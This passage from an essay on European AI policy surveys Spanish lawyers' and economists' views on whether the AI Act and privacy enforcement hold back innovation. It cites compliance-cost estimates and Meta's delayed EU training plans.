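Spanish lawyers and academics have argued the general question more directly than Ortiz. García Mexía (2025), in *IA, Europa, España y el dilema regulación-innovación*, treats the choice between regulation and innovation as a real dilemma. He is a lawyer for the Spanish parliament and also directs the digital law practice of an international firm. He is concerned that Europe, with its regulatory model, struggles to close the gap with the United States and China, and Spain has weaknesses of its own. Suarez Puga (2026), in *¿Regular para innovar?*, starts from the potential of generative AI, which already imitates human tasks reasonably well and could advance science and industry, so any delay would be a serious loss. He is a lawyer at CaixaBank, and banks face the high-risk duties when they use AI to score people for credit.

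The Commission's own figures give this side some support. In 2021 it estimated that for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, or between 5% and 9% of the system's value in total. A large bank can absorb this and spread the fixed part of the work, such as setting up quality management, over dozens of systems, while a start-up with one product cannot. But the law will not impose these costs until December 2027, so they cannot explain why Europe was behind in 2025.

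In *Sobre la falsa elección entre la regulación y la innovación*, a lecture given at a summer school in Zaragoza, the legal scholar Casanovas (2025) denies that we must choose between regulation and innovation. He looks to the responsible use of AI in research and education as a way of regulating it. The Android case would support his view, because there a rule creates room for new products. His position is right, but it leaves the practical work undone. Regulation and innovation can be compatible in general while a particular form that a hiring start-up has to fill in is still a waste of time.

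Judith Arnal, an economist at the Elcano Royal Institute in Madrid, makes a narrower claim that is easier to test. Arnal (2024), in *La Inteligencia Artificial en riesgo en la Unión Europea*, argues that innovation is slowed by how Europe applies its privacy regulation, through a complicated set of authorities that reach contradictory interpretations, rather than by the regulation itself. Meta's experience supports her argument. In June 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the company to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and Meta responded by holding back its assistant in the EU until March 2025. In May 2025 the same authority let the training go ahead with extra safeguards, although the text of the law had not changed.

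The debate has since widened from building AI to using it. *Innovación y protección en la difícil senda regulatoria de la IA* (Alameda Castillo, 2026) begins with a recent remark by Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, that Europe does not want to fall behind in deploying AI, where it still trails the United States. Hospitals and employers that are slow or cautious about adopting AI can cause that kind of lag even without the AI Act.

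Ortiz is not known to have taken a side between García Mexía and Casanovas. His reading of the OpenEvidence case is closest to Arnal's, since both looked beyond the AI Act to privacy law, but he discussed what the law requires, while she discussed the authorities who apply it. He said on air that he could "defend the European Union a little" in this case, and went little further than that.
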